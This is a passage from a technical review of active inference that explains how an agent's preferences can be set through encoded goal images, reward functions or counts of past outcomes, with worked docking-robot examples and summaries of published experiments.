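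Champion and colleagues ask whether agents behave differently when they minimise the bound instead of the smaller quantity. The docking robot can behave differently. With the preferences in the table and a precision of 1, it goes with probability 0.91 under the state version, which is the bound, and 0.73 under the observation version. The two versions can also rank policies differently. Suppose the robot can choose between a manoeuvre that always docks and one that docks nine times in ten. The state version scores them 0.376 and 0.363, and lower is better, so the robot prefers the fallible manoeuvre. The observation version scores them 0.331 and 0.348, which reverses the order. A low bound guarantees a low value of the smaller quantity, but the policy that minimises the bound may not minimise the smaller quantity.

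The state version has a more rigorous published justification than the observation version, though it starts from the assumption that an agent will reach its preferred states. Only the observation version equals the formula with information gain and expected log preference. Champion and colleagues consider state preferences safer when an agent needs preferences over both states and observations, since every distribution over states is valid. They add that state preferences may be hard to specify in deep active inference, where neural networks learn the states, because the latent representation can be entangled and lack an interpretation.

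### Latent goals in simulation and on a robot

In *Deep Active Inference for Autonomous Robot Navigation*, Çatal, Wauthier and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the goal, so they didn't have to interpret the latent states. They drove a Kuka Youbot, a small wheeled robot, up and down the aisles of a warehouse lab for two hours while it recorded its velocity and images from a front camera. They used these recordings to train an encoder, a decoder and a transition network, which predicts the next latent state, a vector of 128 numbers. The preference was the distribution of latent states while the robot drove in the middle of an aisle.

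To plan, the robot imagined driving straight, turning left and turning right over 10, 25 or 55 time steps. It took the first action of the imagined run with the lowest expected free energy, then planned again. Each trial began at a random position and angle. In the trial they describe, the robot turned, followed the middle of the aisle to the end and turned round. It also recovered when someone pushed it off course. By their account, this was the first use of active inference for real-world robot navigation. This illustrative trial shows that the method can work on real camera images, but not how often it does.

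A longer article from the same year, *Learning Generative State Space Models for Active Inference* (Çatal, Wauthier and colleagues, 2020), added two simulated tasks. In the first, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The agent received a noisy reading of the car's position but not its velocity, and its model's latent state consisted of four numbers. To set the preference, Çatal and colleagues drove the car to the top by hand, took the model's latent state at the end of the run, and centred a Gaussian with a variance of 1 on it. After training on 100 episodes of random driving, the agent reached the top consistently. Trained on at most 1,000 episodes, it outperformed a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning method, trained on up to 10,000.

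The other task was to keep a racing car on a road seen from above. The encoder compressed 96-by-96-pixel colour images into 16 latent numbers. The car always starts in the middle of the road, so the first frame served as the goal image. The agent learned its model from a few human drives and collected high rewards, whereas the deep Q-network needed many more episodes. The comparison is uneven because the Q-network had to learn from its own driving, while the active inference agent learned from people who already drove well.

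It is also hard to tell how much the latent goal contributed to this result. Çatal and colleagues divide the entropy of the predicted images by a constant ρ before adding it to the risk, and they set ρ to 0.0001 for the racing car. By their formula, this multiplies the entropy by 10,000, so much of the agent's behaviour may have come from avoiding uncertain predictions.

### What a latent match saves

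A planner that works with a learned model already predicts latent states, so it can compare them directly with an encoded goal. When the prediction and the target are both Gaussians with a variance of 1, the divergence is half the sum of squared differences between their means. This has the same form as the pixel comparison, but for the racing car it has 16 terms instead of one for each of the 27,648 colour values in an image. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) defines its preferences in latent space because its planner works entirely in that space.

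This saves only some of the computation if the rest of the score requires images. Çatal and colleagues still decoded every imagined state to estimate how uncertain the predicted images were. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* instead uses disagreement among an ensemble of models as a proxy for uncertainty.

### How a stored goal can go wrong

A latent goal is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the networks that produced it. Çatal and colleagues warn that further training can change what those numbers mean. Suppose one latent number is about 2 when the docking robot is at the charger and about −2 when it is elsewhere. A retrained encoder might reverse the sign, and if the other networks change to match, the free energy stays the same and does not reveal the change. The stored goal of 2 would then stand for "elsewhere". With a variance of 1, the penalty would be 8 nats for a correctly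 docked robot and zero for a robot elsewhere. The simplest precaution is to keep the original goal images, along with any earlier frames the encoder needs, and encode them again after each round of training.

A goal image may also not specify the whole state. A single frame of the robot at the charger may not show whether it is parked or driving past. An encoder with a latent number for speed must still assign it a value, perhaps an average of the speeds associated with similar images, and the agent will treat this estimate as part of the goal. The hill-climbing experiment avoided this problem by using the latent state at the end of a full drive, after the model had received observations of the car moving. A designer can also widen the preferred distribution over latent numbers that do not matter, if it is clear which ones they are, or learn the goal from many successful trajectories instead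 of one image.

Objects hidden from the camera cause a similar difficulty. A closed pot looks the same in a photograph whether or not it has a ball inside. If the designer wants the ball in the pot, the encoder can represent that goal only if its input also shows the ball going in.

Even a complete and current goal may be a poor guide, because nothing in the training makes distance between latent states correspond to progress. The room's brightness affects every pixel, so training on reconstruction strongly favours encoding it. The goal will then include the lighting on the day the designer took the picture, just as a goal image does. Suppose the latent number for brightness ranges from −3 to 3 and the one for the robot's position from −1 to 1. If the preference has a variance of 1 for both, changing the brightness from its goal value by half its range lowers the log preference by 4.5 nats,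 but moving the robot from the charger to the far side of the room lowers it by only 2.

In the hill-climbing task, a sensible distance measure can still favour the wrong plan. The agent adds up the divergence from the goal at every time step, so backing away from the hill counts against a plan, even though it is the only way up. When the car started at rest, driving constantly to the right had the lowest total divergence of all the plans, although it could not reach the top. Çatal and colleagues got the agent to back up first by giving ten times the weight to the entropy of predicted observations, which favoured the successful plan because its outcome was more certain.

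Another mismatch arises because the goal and the predictions come from different networks. The encoder receives the goal image, but the transition network must predict future states without an image. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* uses its title phrase for the task-relevant signal that the transition network loses as a result. If the encoder represents a green light as 1 and a red light as −1, but the transition network always predicts 0, every policy receives the same penalty of half a nat for the light. The light's colour therefore cannot influence the agent's choice, even though the goal contains the right one.

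### Later work on navigation and image goals

The warehouse robot had learned that aisles are straight and how to avoid obstacles, but it could not tell one aisle from another, so a latent goal in such a model can specify "in the middle of an aisle" but not "in the third aisle". *Home Run* (2022) summarises a later two-level model by Çatal and colleagues. The lower level combines what the robot sees with its position and orientation, and the upper level holds a coarse map of places, so a state can identify a particular location.

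Recent work has also weakened the case against image goals, at least for a fixed camera. In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference with a Temporally Hierarchical World Model*, Fujii and Murata (2025) gave a real robot arm a picture of the desired scene, for example with a ball moved from a dish to a pan. Their agent learns latent states, but its preference is still over images. It predicts the outcomes of 64 learned actions, each about 50 time steps long, decodes the predictions into images and compares them with the goal. It predicts the end of each action directly, so evaluating all 64 takes 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 milliseconds when it predicts every step in turn.

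The arm succeeded in 70.7 per cent of 164 trials, compared with 24.4 per cent for a diffusion policy, a network trained on demonstrations to generate actions directly from recent images and the goal image. Fujii and Murata did not test an encoded goal, so the experiment does not show which kind of target is better. They attribute most failures to inconsistent predictions. In some trials, the model predicted that the arm would deliver a ball it had never grasped. An agent with an encoded goal would be exposed to the same error.

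In a simulated benchmark, the agent succeeded in 93.8 per cent of trials with a drawer, but in only 11.8 per cent with a small indicator light and in none with a light bulb. The bulb task was feasible, since the diffusion policy succeeded in 52.6 per cent of trials. The agent probably failed partly because a lit bulb, like the charger's light, changes few pixels. Encoding the goal would help only if the encoder had learned to represent the bulb.

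## Using rewards as preferences

Many simulated tasks come with a reward function, which assigns a number to every outcome. These numbers already rank the outcomes, so the designer does not need to provide an image of the goal or encode it into a latent state. The designer still has to incorporate the rewards into the agent's probabilistic model. Researchers do this in three ways, which are easy to confuse because each can use an exponential to turn rewards into probabilities.

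### Reward as the probability of being optimal

Control as inference is a branch of reinforcement learning that treats choosing actions as a problem of probabilistic inference. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, compare it term by term with active inference. It adds a yes-or-no variable to the model for every time step, which stands for whether that step was optimal, and derives its probability from the reward r:

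p(optimal | s, a) = exp( r(s, a) )

The agent then assumes that every step will be optimal and infers which actions it must be taking. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the rewards must be zero or negative. If the docking robot received a reward of 1 for a green light, the formula would give a probability of 2.72. Subtracting 1 from both rewards fixes this. Green then has a reward of 0 and a probability of 1, and red has a reward of −1 and a probability of 0.368.

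The subtraction is harmless if all policies last the same number of steps, but it changes the task if the robot can end an episode early. Originally, three steps with a green light earn 3 and stopping after one step earns 1. After the subtraction, both earn 0.

Conditioning on success can also make an agent reckless. Suppose the robot can take a short cut, which half the time works (reward 0) and half the time sends it down a staircase (reward −10), or a slow route with a certain reward of −1. Conditioning on success weights each route by its average exp(reward), which is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × exp(−10), or 0.500, for the short cut and exp(−1), or 0.368, for the slow route. Inference favours the short cut, although its expected reward is −5. The usual remedy, according to Millidge and colleagues, is to fix the agent's beliefs about how states change to its transition model, so that it can influence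 events only through its actions. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* achieves the same effect by adding an entropy correction to the free energy. The agent then maximises expected reward and takes the slow route.

In the expected free energy, the log probability of optimality takes the place of the log preference, but the rest of the score differs from that of control as inference. With hidden states, control as inference adds a penalty for ambiguity but has no information gain. Expected free energy contains the same penalty when written as risk plus ambiguity, so the remaining difference is the entropy of the predicted observations, which only active inference rewards. Millidge and colleagues present the penalty as something active inference lacks because they write expected free energy as information gain plus preference. Suppose two places offer the robot equally clear views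 and equal rewards, but it already knows what it will see at one of them. Control as inference rates them equally, while expected free energy favours the less predictable one. A control-as-inference agent explores only by varying its actions at random.

### Reward as a sensor reading

The agent can also receive its reward as one more observation, as in *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019). The reward has its own channel, and the designer fills in a preference table for it as for any other channel, with the highest reward preferred. The reward can be positive or negative, since it is only a label for a reading. But the agent must receive that reading, and its likelihood must include the probability of each reward in each state.

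Such a channel enters the expected free energy twice, through risk and through information gain. Suppose the docking robot has an error-free meter that reads 1 when it is docked and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets a preference of 0.953 for a reading of 1. "Go" then scores 2.28 nats better than "stay". The preference contributes 2.10 nats of this difference, and information gain contributes 0.18 because the meter reveals whether the robot has docked. If the robot planned with the same reward but never received the reading, it would depend on the light for information, and information gain would contribute only 0.09 nats.

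*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) describes how the agent can learn where rewards occur by counting. Each column of the likelihood table gets a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over probability tables that the agent updates by adding counts. Suppose the robot begins with one count for "reward" and one for "no reward" when docked, so it expects a reward half the time. After nine rewards and one failure, the counts are 10 and 2 and the expected probability is 0.83. If the robot is only 94.7 per cent sure that it has docked, it adds 0.947 to the docked column and 0.053 to the other. A higher total count means the agent is more confident, so each new observation changes its estimate less. One more reward moves a table with counts of 1 and 1 from 0.50 to 0.67, but a table with 10 and 10 only to 0.52. The agent learns how to get the reward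 this way, while its preference for the reward stays the same.

Da Costa and colleagues justify moving the preference from states to observations by assuming that inference is accurate and that the two risks are therefore equal. The docking robot is a counterexample, since it applies Bayes' rule exactly and its two risks still differ.

### Reward as the shape of the preference distribution

The most direct method uses the reward R, multiplied by a precision β, as the log-preference in the softmax formula:

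C(o) = exp( β R(o) ) / Σ exp( β R(o′) )

The precision β sets how sharply the distribution concentrates on high-reward outcomes. It is separate from the precision γ, which is used to turn policy scores into probabilities. The same formula works for states. The designer must know the reward of every outcome and choose β. The rewards can have any sign, because only the differences between log-preferences matter. The resulting distribution is used as the preference distribution in the risk term, and the ambiguity term is unchanged.

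With a reward of 1 for green and 0 for red, two values of β give the docking robot these scores:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for green | 0.622 | 0.953 |
| Expected free energy of "go" (nats) | 0.403 | 0.578 |
| Expected free energy of "stay" (nats) | 0.739 | 2.138 |
| Gap between the policies (nats) | 0.34 | 1.56 |
| Part of the gap due to reward (nats) | 0.25 | 1.47 |
| Part due to information gain (nats) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
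| Probability of "go" at γ = 1 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

The reward part is β times 0.49, the difference in the chance of a green light. The information part does not depend on β, so a lower β makes information more important relative to reward. If we divide the score by β, a nat of information is worth 1/β units of reward. At a β of 0.5, that is 2 units, twice the reward for a green light.

This can change what the robot does. Suppose it can also make a cautious approach, which docks only half the time but ends with a close view, from which the light's colour matches the state with probability 0.95. The cautious approach has a 0.5 chance of green and an information gain of 0.495 nats, compared with 0.76 and 0.191 nats for "go". The robot prefers the cautious approach when β is below about 1.17 and "go" when β is higher.

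Millidge and colleagues write the log preference, rather than the preference itself, as proportional to the exponential of the reward. The logarithm seems to be a slip, since it would make the log preference grow exponentially with reward, and their argument treats maximising the log preference as maximising the reward.

Camera images cause less trouble with rewards than with a goal image. The normalising sum covers every possible picture, but it is the same for every policy, so an agent that scores policies by information gain and expected log preference can leave it out. A reward for docking also doesn't depend on the brightness of the room. The agent must still predict the reward of a future it has not seen, usually with a network that estimates reward from latent states and must be trained on images with known rewards. A reward also can't make up for relevant detail the model has lost,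 as Dreamer's failure in the arm task with changing backgrounds showed.

### When minimising expected free energy maximises reward

Exponentiating a reward does not by itself produce a reward maximiser, since the agent with a β of 0.5 may choose to look instead of dock. Da Costa and colleagues (*Neural Computation*, 2023) prove that it does under certain conditions. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the task has a fixed number of steps, and that the agent knows the transition probabilities and the reward function. The preference is an exponential of the reward over states, and β goes to infinity, so in the limit the agent prefers only the states with the highest reward.

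In the limit of infinite β, the policy with the lowest expected free energy is one of those with the highest expected reward. If several policies tie, the one with the highest entropy over future states is chosen. If the robot earns 1 for being docked, its expected reward falls short of the maximum by 0.2 after "go" and 0.9 after "stay". For large β, the risks grow roughly as 0.2β and 0.9β, while the entropy stays bounded and so has less and less influence. Both scores go to infinity with β, so a program must use a finite β that is large enough for the reward to dominate.

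However, a robot can sometimes earn more by choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one than by following the best fixed sequence. Suppose the robot makes two moves and earns a reward of 1 if it is docked at the end. A fast first move puts it just left or just right of the charger with equal probability. It can see which side it is on, and turning towards the charger then docks it for certain. A careful first move puts it in front of the charger at a bad angle, from which driving forward docks it 70 per cent of the time. The fixed sequence "fast, then right" succeeds half the time, and so does "fast, then left". The best fixed sequence is therefore the careful move followed by driving forward, which earns 0.7 on average. A robot that makes the fast move and chooses its turn after seeing where it landed earns 1.

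The standard form of active inference scores fixed sequences of actions, so it makes the careful move. Replanning after the first move does not help, because the robot has already given up the better option. Da Costa and colleagues call a decision rule Bellman optimal if it earns the highest expected reward from every state at every time. They prove that the standard scheme is Bellman optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but not generally when it plans further.

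Sophisticated inference, a recursive form of active inference, removes the limitation. It scores an action by its immediate risk plus the expected score of the best action afterwards:

G(a | s) = KL( p(s′ | s, a) ‖ C(s′) ) + E( G(a′ | s′) )

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action with the lowest G in that state. The calculation starts with the last move. In the example, the robot first works out that it should turn right from the left side and left from the right side, and then scores the fast move as certain to succeed. As β goes to infinity, this procedure becomes backward induction, which is Bellman optimal for any finite number of steps.

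Both results carry over to agents that cannot see the state, provided they infer it exactly. Practical versions of sophisticated inference usually rely on approximations, so their guarantee is weaker. Da Costa and colleagues nevertheless expect sophisticated inference to "vastly outperform" the standard scheme in most tasks that involve maximising reward. Their theorems do not measure the difference, which varies with how often the best later action depends on what happens first.

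### How much reward information is worth

When states are hidden, a good plan must anticipate what the agent will learn. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, compares three agents that all update their beliefs as observations arrive but plan differently. The Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward, taking into account how each future observation will change its beliefs and its next action. The open-loop agent maximises the same reward but plans as though no further observations will come. The agent that minimises standard expected free energy also plans this way, but adds information gain to the reward.

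Information gain thus compensates for a defect of the planner. The Bayes-optimal agent needs no such bonus, because a useful observation already raises the reward it expects. Wei derives an upper bound on how much reward each of the other two agents loses compared with it. The bound for the open-loop agent has a part proportional to

δ R / (1 − δ)² × average information gain

where R is the largest reward and δ is the discount factor, by which future rewards lose value at each step. For the agent with information gain, this part is smaller by 1 / (1 − δ) times the average information gain, with the same constant in front. If R is 1 and δ is 0.9, the reduction is one ninth. At a δ of 0.99, which corresponds to a much longer horizon, it is about one hundredth.

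The theorem only modestly supports using expected free energy to earn reward. It compares upper bounds, and an agent with a smaller upper bound may not lose less in practice. It also assumes that each step brings an information gain of at least 2 nats. The robot's two-colour light provides at most 0.693 nats, so the theorem does not cover it. Wei acknowledges that the assumptions are conservative and that many environments reveal their hidden states within a few steps, after which the three agents behave much alike.

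Wei also makes an assumption directly about the preferences, which is that the reward an agent gains from a new observation must, on average, outweigh the future information gain it loses. The agent loses information gain because the observation reduces its uncertainty and leaves it less to learn. An agent that gives too much weight to information gain can therefore be distracted from its task, like the robot that prefers the close view. Since the Bayes-optimal policy is rarely known beforehand, Wei suggests making the differences in reward sufficiently large.

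The best β therefore depends on the planner. Sophisticated inference already anticipates future observations, so adding information gain counts some of their value twice, and a high β brings the agent closer to maximising reward. The standard scheme plans without anticipating those observations, and a very high β removes information gain, the only term that compensates for this. A designer who applied the theorem's infinite β to a standard agent would get Wei's open-loop agent.

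### Agents trained on environment rewards

Around 2020, researchers began to use environment rewards as preferences in active inference agents with neural networks. Their planning methods varied. Beren Millidge used policy gradients, which adjust the network that chooses actions. Alexander Tschantz and co-workers used the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again near them. Zafeirios Fountas and co-workers combined a tree search with networks that learn to plan. According to Wei, the experiments by Millidge and by Tschantz's group showed that information gain helps agents explore more of the environment before collecting reward, and often improves their performance.

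Early assessments of these agents disagreed. Da Costa and colleagues report that active inference often matched or beat reinforcement learning on tasks with rewards, and did markedly better in environments that changed. They still considered it an unsolved problem to scale active inference to the harder tasks that reinforcement learning handles. Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (*Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, 2020) judged that active inference had not yet produced controllers competitive with advanced optimal control. Both could be right, since the first comparison was mostly with learning agents and the second was with controllers that exploit a known model of the machine. Neither assessment shows how active inference would compare with the reinforcement learning of 2026.

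*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* tests which parts of the score matter in three grid worlds, using exponentiated rewards as preferences. Planning with the full expected free energy outperformed versions without the information terms and a version without the correction against wishful planning. In some of these worlds, a sensing action helps only by teaching the agent about its own model's parameters. An earlier method that alternates between updating beliefs and updating the information terms did not find such actions, but a method that optimises both together did. The worlds are small and the comparisons are with reduced versions of the same agent, so they provide little evidence about performance on images.

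A single reward may also be the wrong way to specify a physical robot's preferences. *Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference* (Amorese, Wakayama and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot arm that washes and dries dishes. The arm can put a fragile jar quickly on a high rack or take longer and put it safely on the floor. The user supplies a normal distribution over time and risk instead of combining them into one number. The mean gives the preferred trade-off, and the spread sets how far the robot may depart from it to learn about other trade-offs. A separate planner guarantees that every candidate plan completes the task.

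Unlike an exponentiated reward for speed, a normal preference has a peak. If the user prefers 60 seconds with a standard deviation of 10, a plan that takes 40 seconds gets the same 2-nat penalty as one that takes 80. Amorese and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing only among plans that can't be improved on one cost without getting worse on another. Once the robot has learned the plans' costs, it rules out the 60-second plan if the 40-second plan is no riskier. The method outperformed the alternatives they tested in simulations and benchmarks with arms and mobile robots, and they also demonstrated the dishwashing task on a real arm.

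### Whether preferences are rewards under another name

Some researchers present active inference as a way to do without rewards. Sajid and colleagues argue that reward functions are difficult to write and that active inference bypasses the problem by replacing them with beliefs about preferred outcomes. In their tests without a reward signal, the active inference agent still sought information, while a simple Q-learning agent did not. A Bayesian reinforcement learning agent behaved much like the active inference agent, however, so this ability is not unique to active inference. (Sajid and colleagues also let agents learn preferences without a reward, in a grid world.)

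*Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) likewise states that active inference control "does not require an explicit reward function". Yet its model includes a factor for preferred future observations, which somebody has to specify. According to Mazzaglia and colleagues, the difference is that in reinforcement learning each environment provides its own reward, whereas an active inference agent carries its preferences into any environment. This difference matters more for a theory of animals than for engineering, where the same person may write the reward function and the preference table.

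The mathematics of the preference term supports the opposing view. Any log preference can serve as a reward and any reward can be converted into a log preference, as Da Costa and colleagues point out and Sajid and colleagues concede. The robot's 0.95 preference for green is equivalent to a reward of 2.944 for green and 0 for red. A Gaussian preference around a goal image is equivalent to a reward that decreases as the squared pixel error increases. Imohiosen and colleagues show that active inference amounts to control as inference with hidden states and a cost on observations. In their example, a single inference method estimates the state of a simple system for 50 steps, then starts to control it. The method reaches the same solution as the linear quadratic regulator, a classic controller designed from a cost function.

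The whole expected free energy is harder to translate into a reward. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) notes that active inference encodes goals through priors, while control as inference encodes them through conditioning. Because of this, only the active inference score includes information gain. Information gain depends on what the agent believes, so no reward for outcomes alone can reproduce it. The robot with a 0.76 preference for green chose a fallible manoeuvre over a flawless one, which an agent that maximised the equivalent reward would never do. Reinforcement learning can copy this behaviour if it allows rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs, and Wei uses such rewards to put the two frameworks in a common form.

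Active inference is therefore more than reward maximisation, but its additional terms do not help the designer decide what the agent should prefer. A designer who gives green a preferred probability of 0.95 has made the same choice as one who gives it a reward of 2.944, and a mistake in either number has the same effect on the preference term. A designer who cannot write down a good reward could try to infer one from behaviour, as inverse reinforcement learning does, or let the agent learn its preferences from data.

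## Learning preferences from the agent's own experience

Active inference agents often learn how their world works while their preferences stay fixed. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* (Nehrer, Laursen and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for building such agents and describes their preferences as "immutable". An agent can instead build its preference table from its own history by counting what happens to it and preferring what has happened most, so nobody has to state a goal.

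### Counting outcomes

The method is the Dirichlet counting with which an agent learns where rewards occur, applied to the preference table. The designer gives every outcome a positive starting count. After each episode, the agent adds the outcomes that occurred, multiplied by a learning rate α, and divides by the total to get its new preferences:

count(o) ← count(o) + α × (number of times o occurred)

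C(o) = count(o) / Σ count(o′)

The agent plans the next episode with the updated table. Suppose the docking robot starts with a count of 1 for each light, has a learning rate of 1, and then sees eight red lights and two green.

| | At the start | After 8 red and 2 green |
|---|---|---|
| Counts (red, green) | 1, 1 | 9, 3 |
| Preference for red | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Expected free energy of "go" (nats) | 0.502 | 0.932 |
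| Expected free energy of "stay" (nats) | 0.593 | 0.484 |
| Probability of "stay" at γ = 1 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The robot now prefers to stay away from its charger. The ten lights might date from a day when a box blocked the way, but the rule treats outcomes the robot brought about the same as outcomes forced on it. The robot comes to prefer whatever is familiar, whether or not a designer wanted that.

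The ratio of the starting counts sets the initial preference, and a higher total makes that preference change more slowly, as with the likelihood table. A designer who wants a 0.95 preference for green could start with counts of 95 and 5 or of 1.9 and 0.1. After the same ten lights, the preference for green is still 0.88 with the larger counts but has fallen to 0.33 with the smaller ones. A lower learning rate also slows the change. With flat counts of one and a learning rate of 0.1, the preference for red reaches only 0.60, the same as with flat counts of ten and a learning rate of 1.

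Early outcomes matter more than later ones because they also make the robot more likely to see the same outcome again. "Stay" scores better than "go" once the preference for red exceeds about 0.55, and with flat counts of one, a single red light raises it to 0.67. A robot that always takes the better-scored policy goes to the charger on its first trial and sees green with probability 0.76, after which it prefers green and goes again. In the other 24 per cent of cases the light is red, so the robot stays on the next trial, and staying yields another red light 73 per cent of the time. A few green lights early on could still make it go again. After a hundred trials of staying, with about 73 red lights and 27 green, it would need 34 green lights in a row to do so.

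The robot settles because staying brings its preferences into line with its predictions. If it keeps staying, its preference for red approaches 0.73, which is also the chance of red that it predicts for "stay". When the two distributions are equal, the risk is zero, and the expected free energy of "stay" is just its ambiguity, 0.483 nats, compared with 0.880 for "go". In this respect a learned preference is always attainable, unlike a designer's 0.95 preference for green.

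An agent can also learn preferences by counting internal states instead of observations. It adds its beliefs about those states to the counts, as it does when it learns the likelihood. Da Costa and colleagues warn that an agent which infers its states wrongly will add counts in the wrong places in the likelihood table. The same error in a preference table could lead the robot to prefer a condition it had never been in.

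Learned preferences also differ from habits. *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* notes that an agent can learn every table of its model by counting, and focuses on habits, which the agent learns by counting how often it performs each policy. If someone moved the charger and updated the robot's map, a habit would still favour the old route, but a preference for green would favour the new one.

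### A grid world without rewards

Sajid and colleagues compared active inference with reinforcement learning in a grid world, a frozen lake of three squares by three with a Frisbee in one square and a hole in another. With fixed preferences of 4 nats for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole, the agent scored 99.88 out of 100 on average when the Frisbee and hole stayed in place. With flat preferences that it could not change, it scored 50.03, because it ended up at the Frisbee and in the hole equally often. The two were equally informative, since the agent could work out the location of one by reaching the other.

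In the learning experiments, the agent started with no preferences. Sajid and colleagues first let it learn only the likelihood table, in 15 runs. It crossed the lake without revisiting squares and kept finding new paths after its initial exploration, because it valued only information.

They then fixed the likelihood and let the agent learn only its preferences, starting from a count of one for every outcome. They did ten runs for each of two kinds of outcome. Some agents came to seek the Frisbee and others the hole. An agent that falls into the hole stays there until the limit of 15 moves, so one early fall gives it about a dozen observations of being in a hole. The agent does not register the fall as a failure, because nothing in its model marks holes as bad.

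The preferences were also specific to a time step. Agents that reached their destination after three moves learned a strict preference for it at the fourth step. By counting, the agents thus learned which intermediate outcomes to prefer at which steps, without anyone specifying them.

In a last set of ten runs, the agent learned both tables at once. Every square was attractive at first because the agent could learn about the likelihood by visiting it. As the agent became less uncertain about the likelihood, the learned preference came to dominate its choices, and after five trials it went straight to the hole.

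Sajid and colleagues count such an agent as successful because it has found a consistent way of behaving and maintains it. That may be a reasonable standard for a theory of how organisms settle into a niche, but it is a very weak one for engineering, because a robot that reliably avoids its charger also meets it. Sajid and colleagues present the simulations as illustrations of the concepts. The runs are too few and the lake too small to show how often an accident would decide the outcome in a richer environment.

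### Pepper and preferences over latent states

A camera image almost never repeats exactly, so an agent that counted images would count nearly every one only once. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, avoid this by counting latent states. Their method, Pepper (from "preference learning mechanism"), starts with a neural network model that the agent has already trained by exploring. In one of their environments, the model compresses each image into 50 variables with 64 possible categories each, so the preference table has 3,200 counts regardless of how many images are possible.

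Once the model is ready, Sajid and colleagues freeze its weights. In each episode, the agent chooses actions by expected free energy under its current preferences and stores the observations and latent states. After the episode, it adds these to the counts. Only the preferences change, so any later change in behaviour must come from them. Pepper can instead count reward readings, and the agent starts with no preference among them.

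If the agent counts each latent variable separately, as the update rule implies, the table does not record which values occurred together. Suppose one variable encodes whether the docking robot is at the charger and another encodes the colour of the light. A robot that has been at the charger with a green light ten times and elsewhere with a red light ten times will rate "at the charger, red light" as just as familiar as the two combinations it has experienced.

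The first environment was a frozen lake of 16 by 16 tiles with the reward signal removed. Ten agents each ran for 50 episodes of 50 steps. Sajid and colleagues varied how often the map changed, from never to every step. They measured exploration by the Hausdorff distance between an agent's paths in different episodes, which is the distance from one path to the point on the other that lies farthest from it. The distance is zero if the agent repeats its path exactly, and a single long detour is enough to make it large.

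When the map stayed constant, agents that learned preferences over latent states stayed in a small patch of the lake and became more and more confident that they preferred it. When the map changed every 20 steps, they explored the most and took long paths from their starting points, because new states kept entering the counts and no preference became dominant. When the map changed at every step, they again acted to satisfy their preferences. Each agent had acquired two favoured locations and moved directly to the nearer one, regardless of the map. Sajid and colleagues interpret this as an ability to ignore noise.

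Part of this pattern may have other causes. Agents on the constant map always started from the same tile, while the others started somewhere new each time, which alone would make their paths differ. An agent without preference learning also changed its behaviour as the map became less stable, because there was more uncertainty to resolve. The return to fixed destinations on the most unstable map is harder to explain in these ways, since those agents also had varied starting points.

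Counting rewards instead of latent states worked less well. There were only four reward categories and most of the lake's tiles were neutral, so the counts favoured neutral tiles at every rate of change, though some agents came to prefer a sub-goal tile to a neutral one. When there are few categories, the counts mostly reflect which outcome is common, so Sajid and colleagues recommend a rich set of categories.

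The second environment was a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles, which the agent saw as colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. In the version where the floor kept changing, the three agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls. An agent that started next to a wall stayed there. The agents came to prefer the grey walls because they were easy to find and quickly became familiar. Poor perception was not the cause, since the model predicted the images well.

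Pepper can handle high-dimensional data because it turns images into categories that an agent can count. It also shows that an agent that prefers the familiar may come to prefer the background, since that is often the most frequent thing in a camera's view.

### When familiarity is a useful goal

Seeking the familiar is a poor strategy in a quiet room, but it can produce skill where the world keeps disturbing the agent. The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward an agent for reaching states that are probable given the states it has already seen in the current episode:

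r = ln p(new state | states so far)

In the falling-block game Tetris, pieces pile up in new configurations unless the player clears rows, so keeping the board familiar requires playing well. Agents given only this reward learned to play Tetris, avoid fireballs in the shooting game Doom, and keep a simulated humanoid from falling. Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they are unstable. They acknowledge that the agent may find a trivial solution in a static environment, and Pepper's agents did so in front of the wall.

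SMiRL also accounts for how the agent's own actions will change what is familiar, which Pepper does not do when it plans with the preferences of the last episode. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot exposed to changing weather. Building a shelter is unfamiliar work, but the robot will experience more predictable conditions once inside. An agent whose preferences stayed fixed during planning would consider only that the work is unfamiliar.

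The case for learning preferences is therefore strongest when nobody can say in advance what good behaviour looks like and survival requires some order. Sajid and colleagues add cases in which the right preference changes over time or the designer doesn't know the domain. The case is weaker for the docking robot, because its need is known and ignoring that need has no consequences until the battery is empty.

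### Limiting what the agent comes to prefer

As the counts grow, the agent becomes more confident and its mistakes become harder to undo. Da Costa and colleagues consider this growing confidence acceptable as long as the environment stays relatively constant, and *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) warns that it entrenches beliefs unless the agent also forgets. Both refer to the agent's model of the world, but the arithmetic is the same for preferences. In the grid-world study, for example, a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent that counted where rewards occurred took about 40 episodes to recover after the Frisbee and the hole swapped places, and longer after each further swap.

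One form of forgetting is to clear the learned preferences entirely, which Sajid and colleagues did every five episodes in a variant of Pepper. The five agents then acquired and lost preferences throughout the run and kept exploring, even on a constant map. Clearing the preferences prevents an early accident from having a permanent effect, but it also leaves the agent without a lasting goal.

*Active inference and the two-step task*, which models how people learn in a choice experiment, uses a gentler rule. The counts decay towards their starting values at a rate ν:

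count ← (1 − ν) × count + ν × starting count

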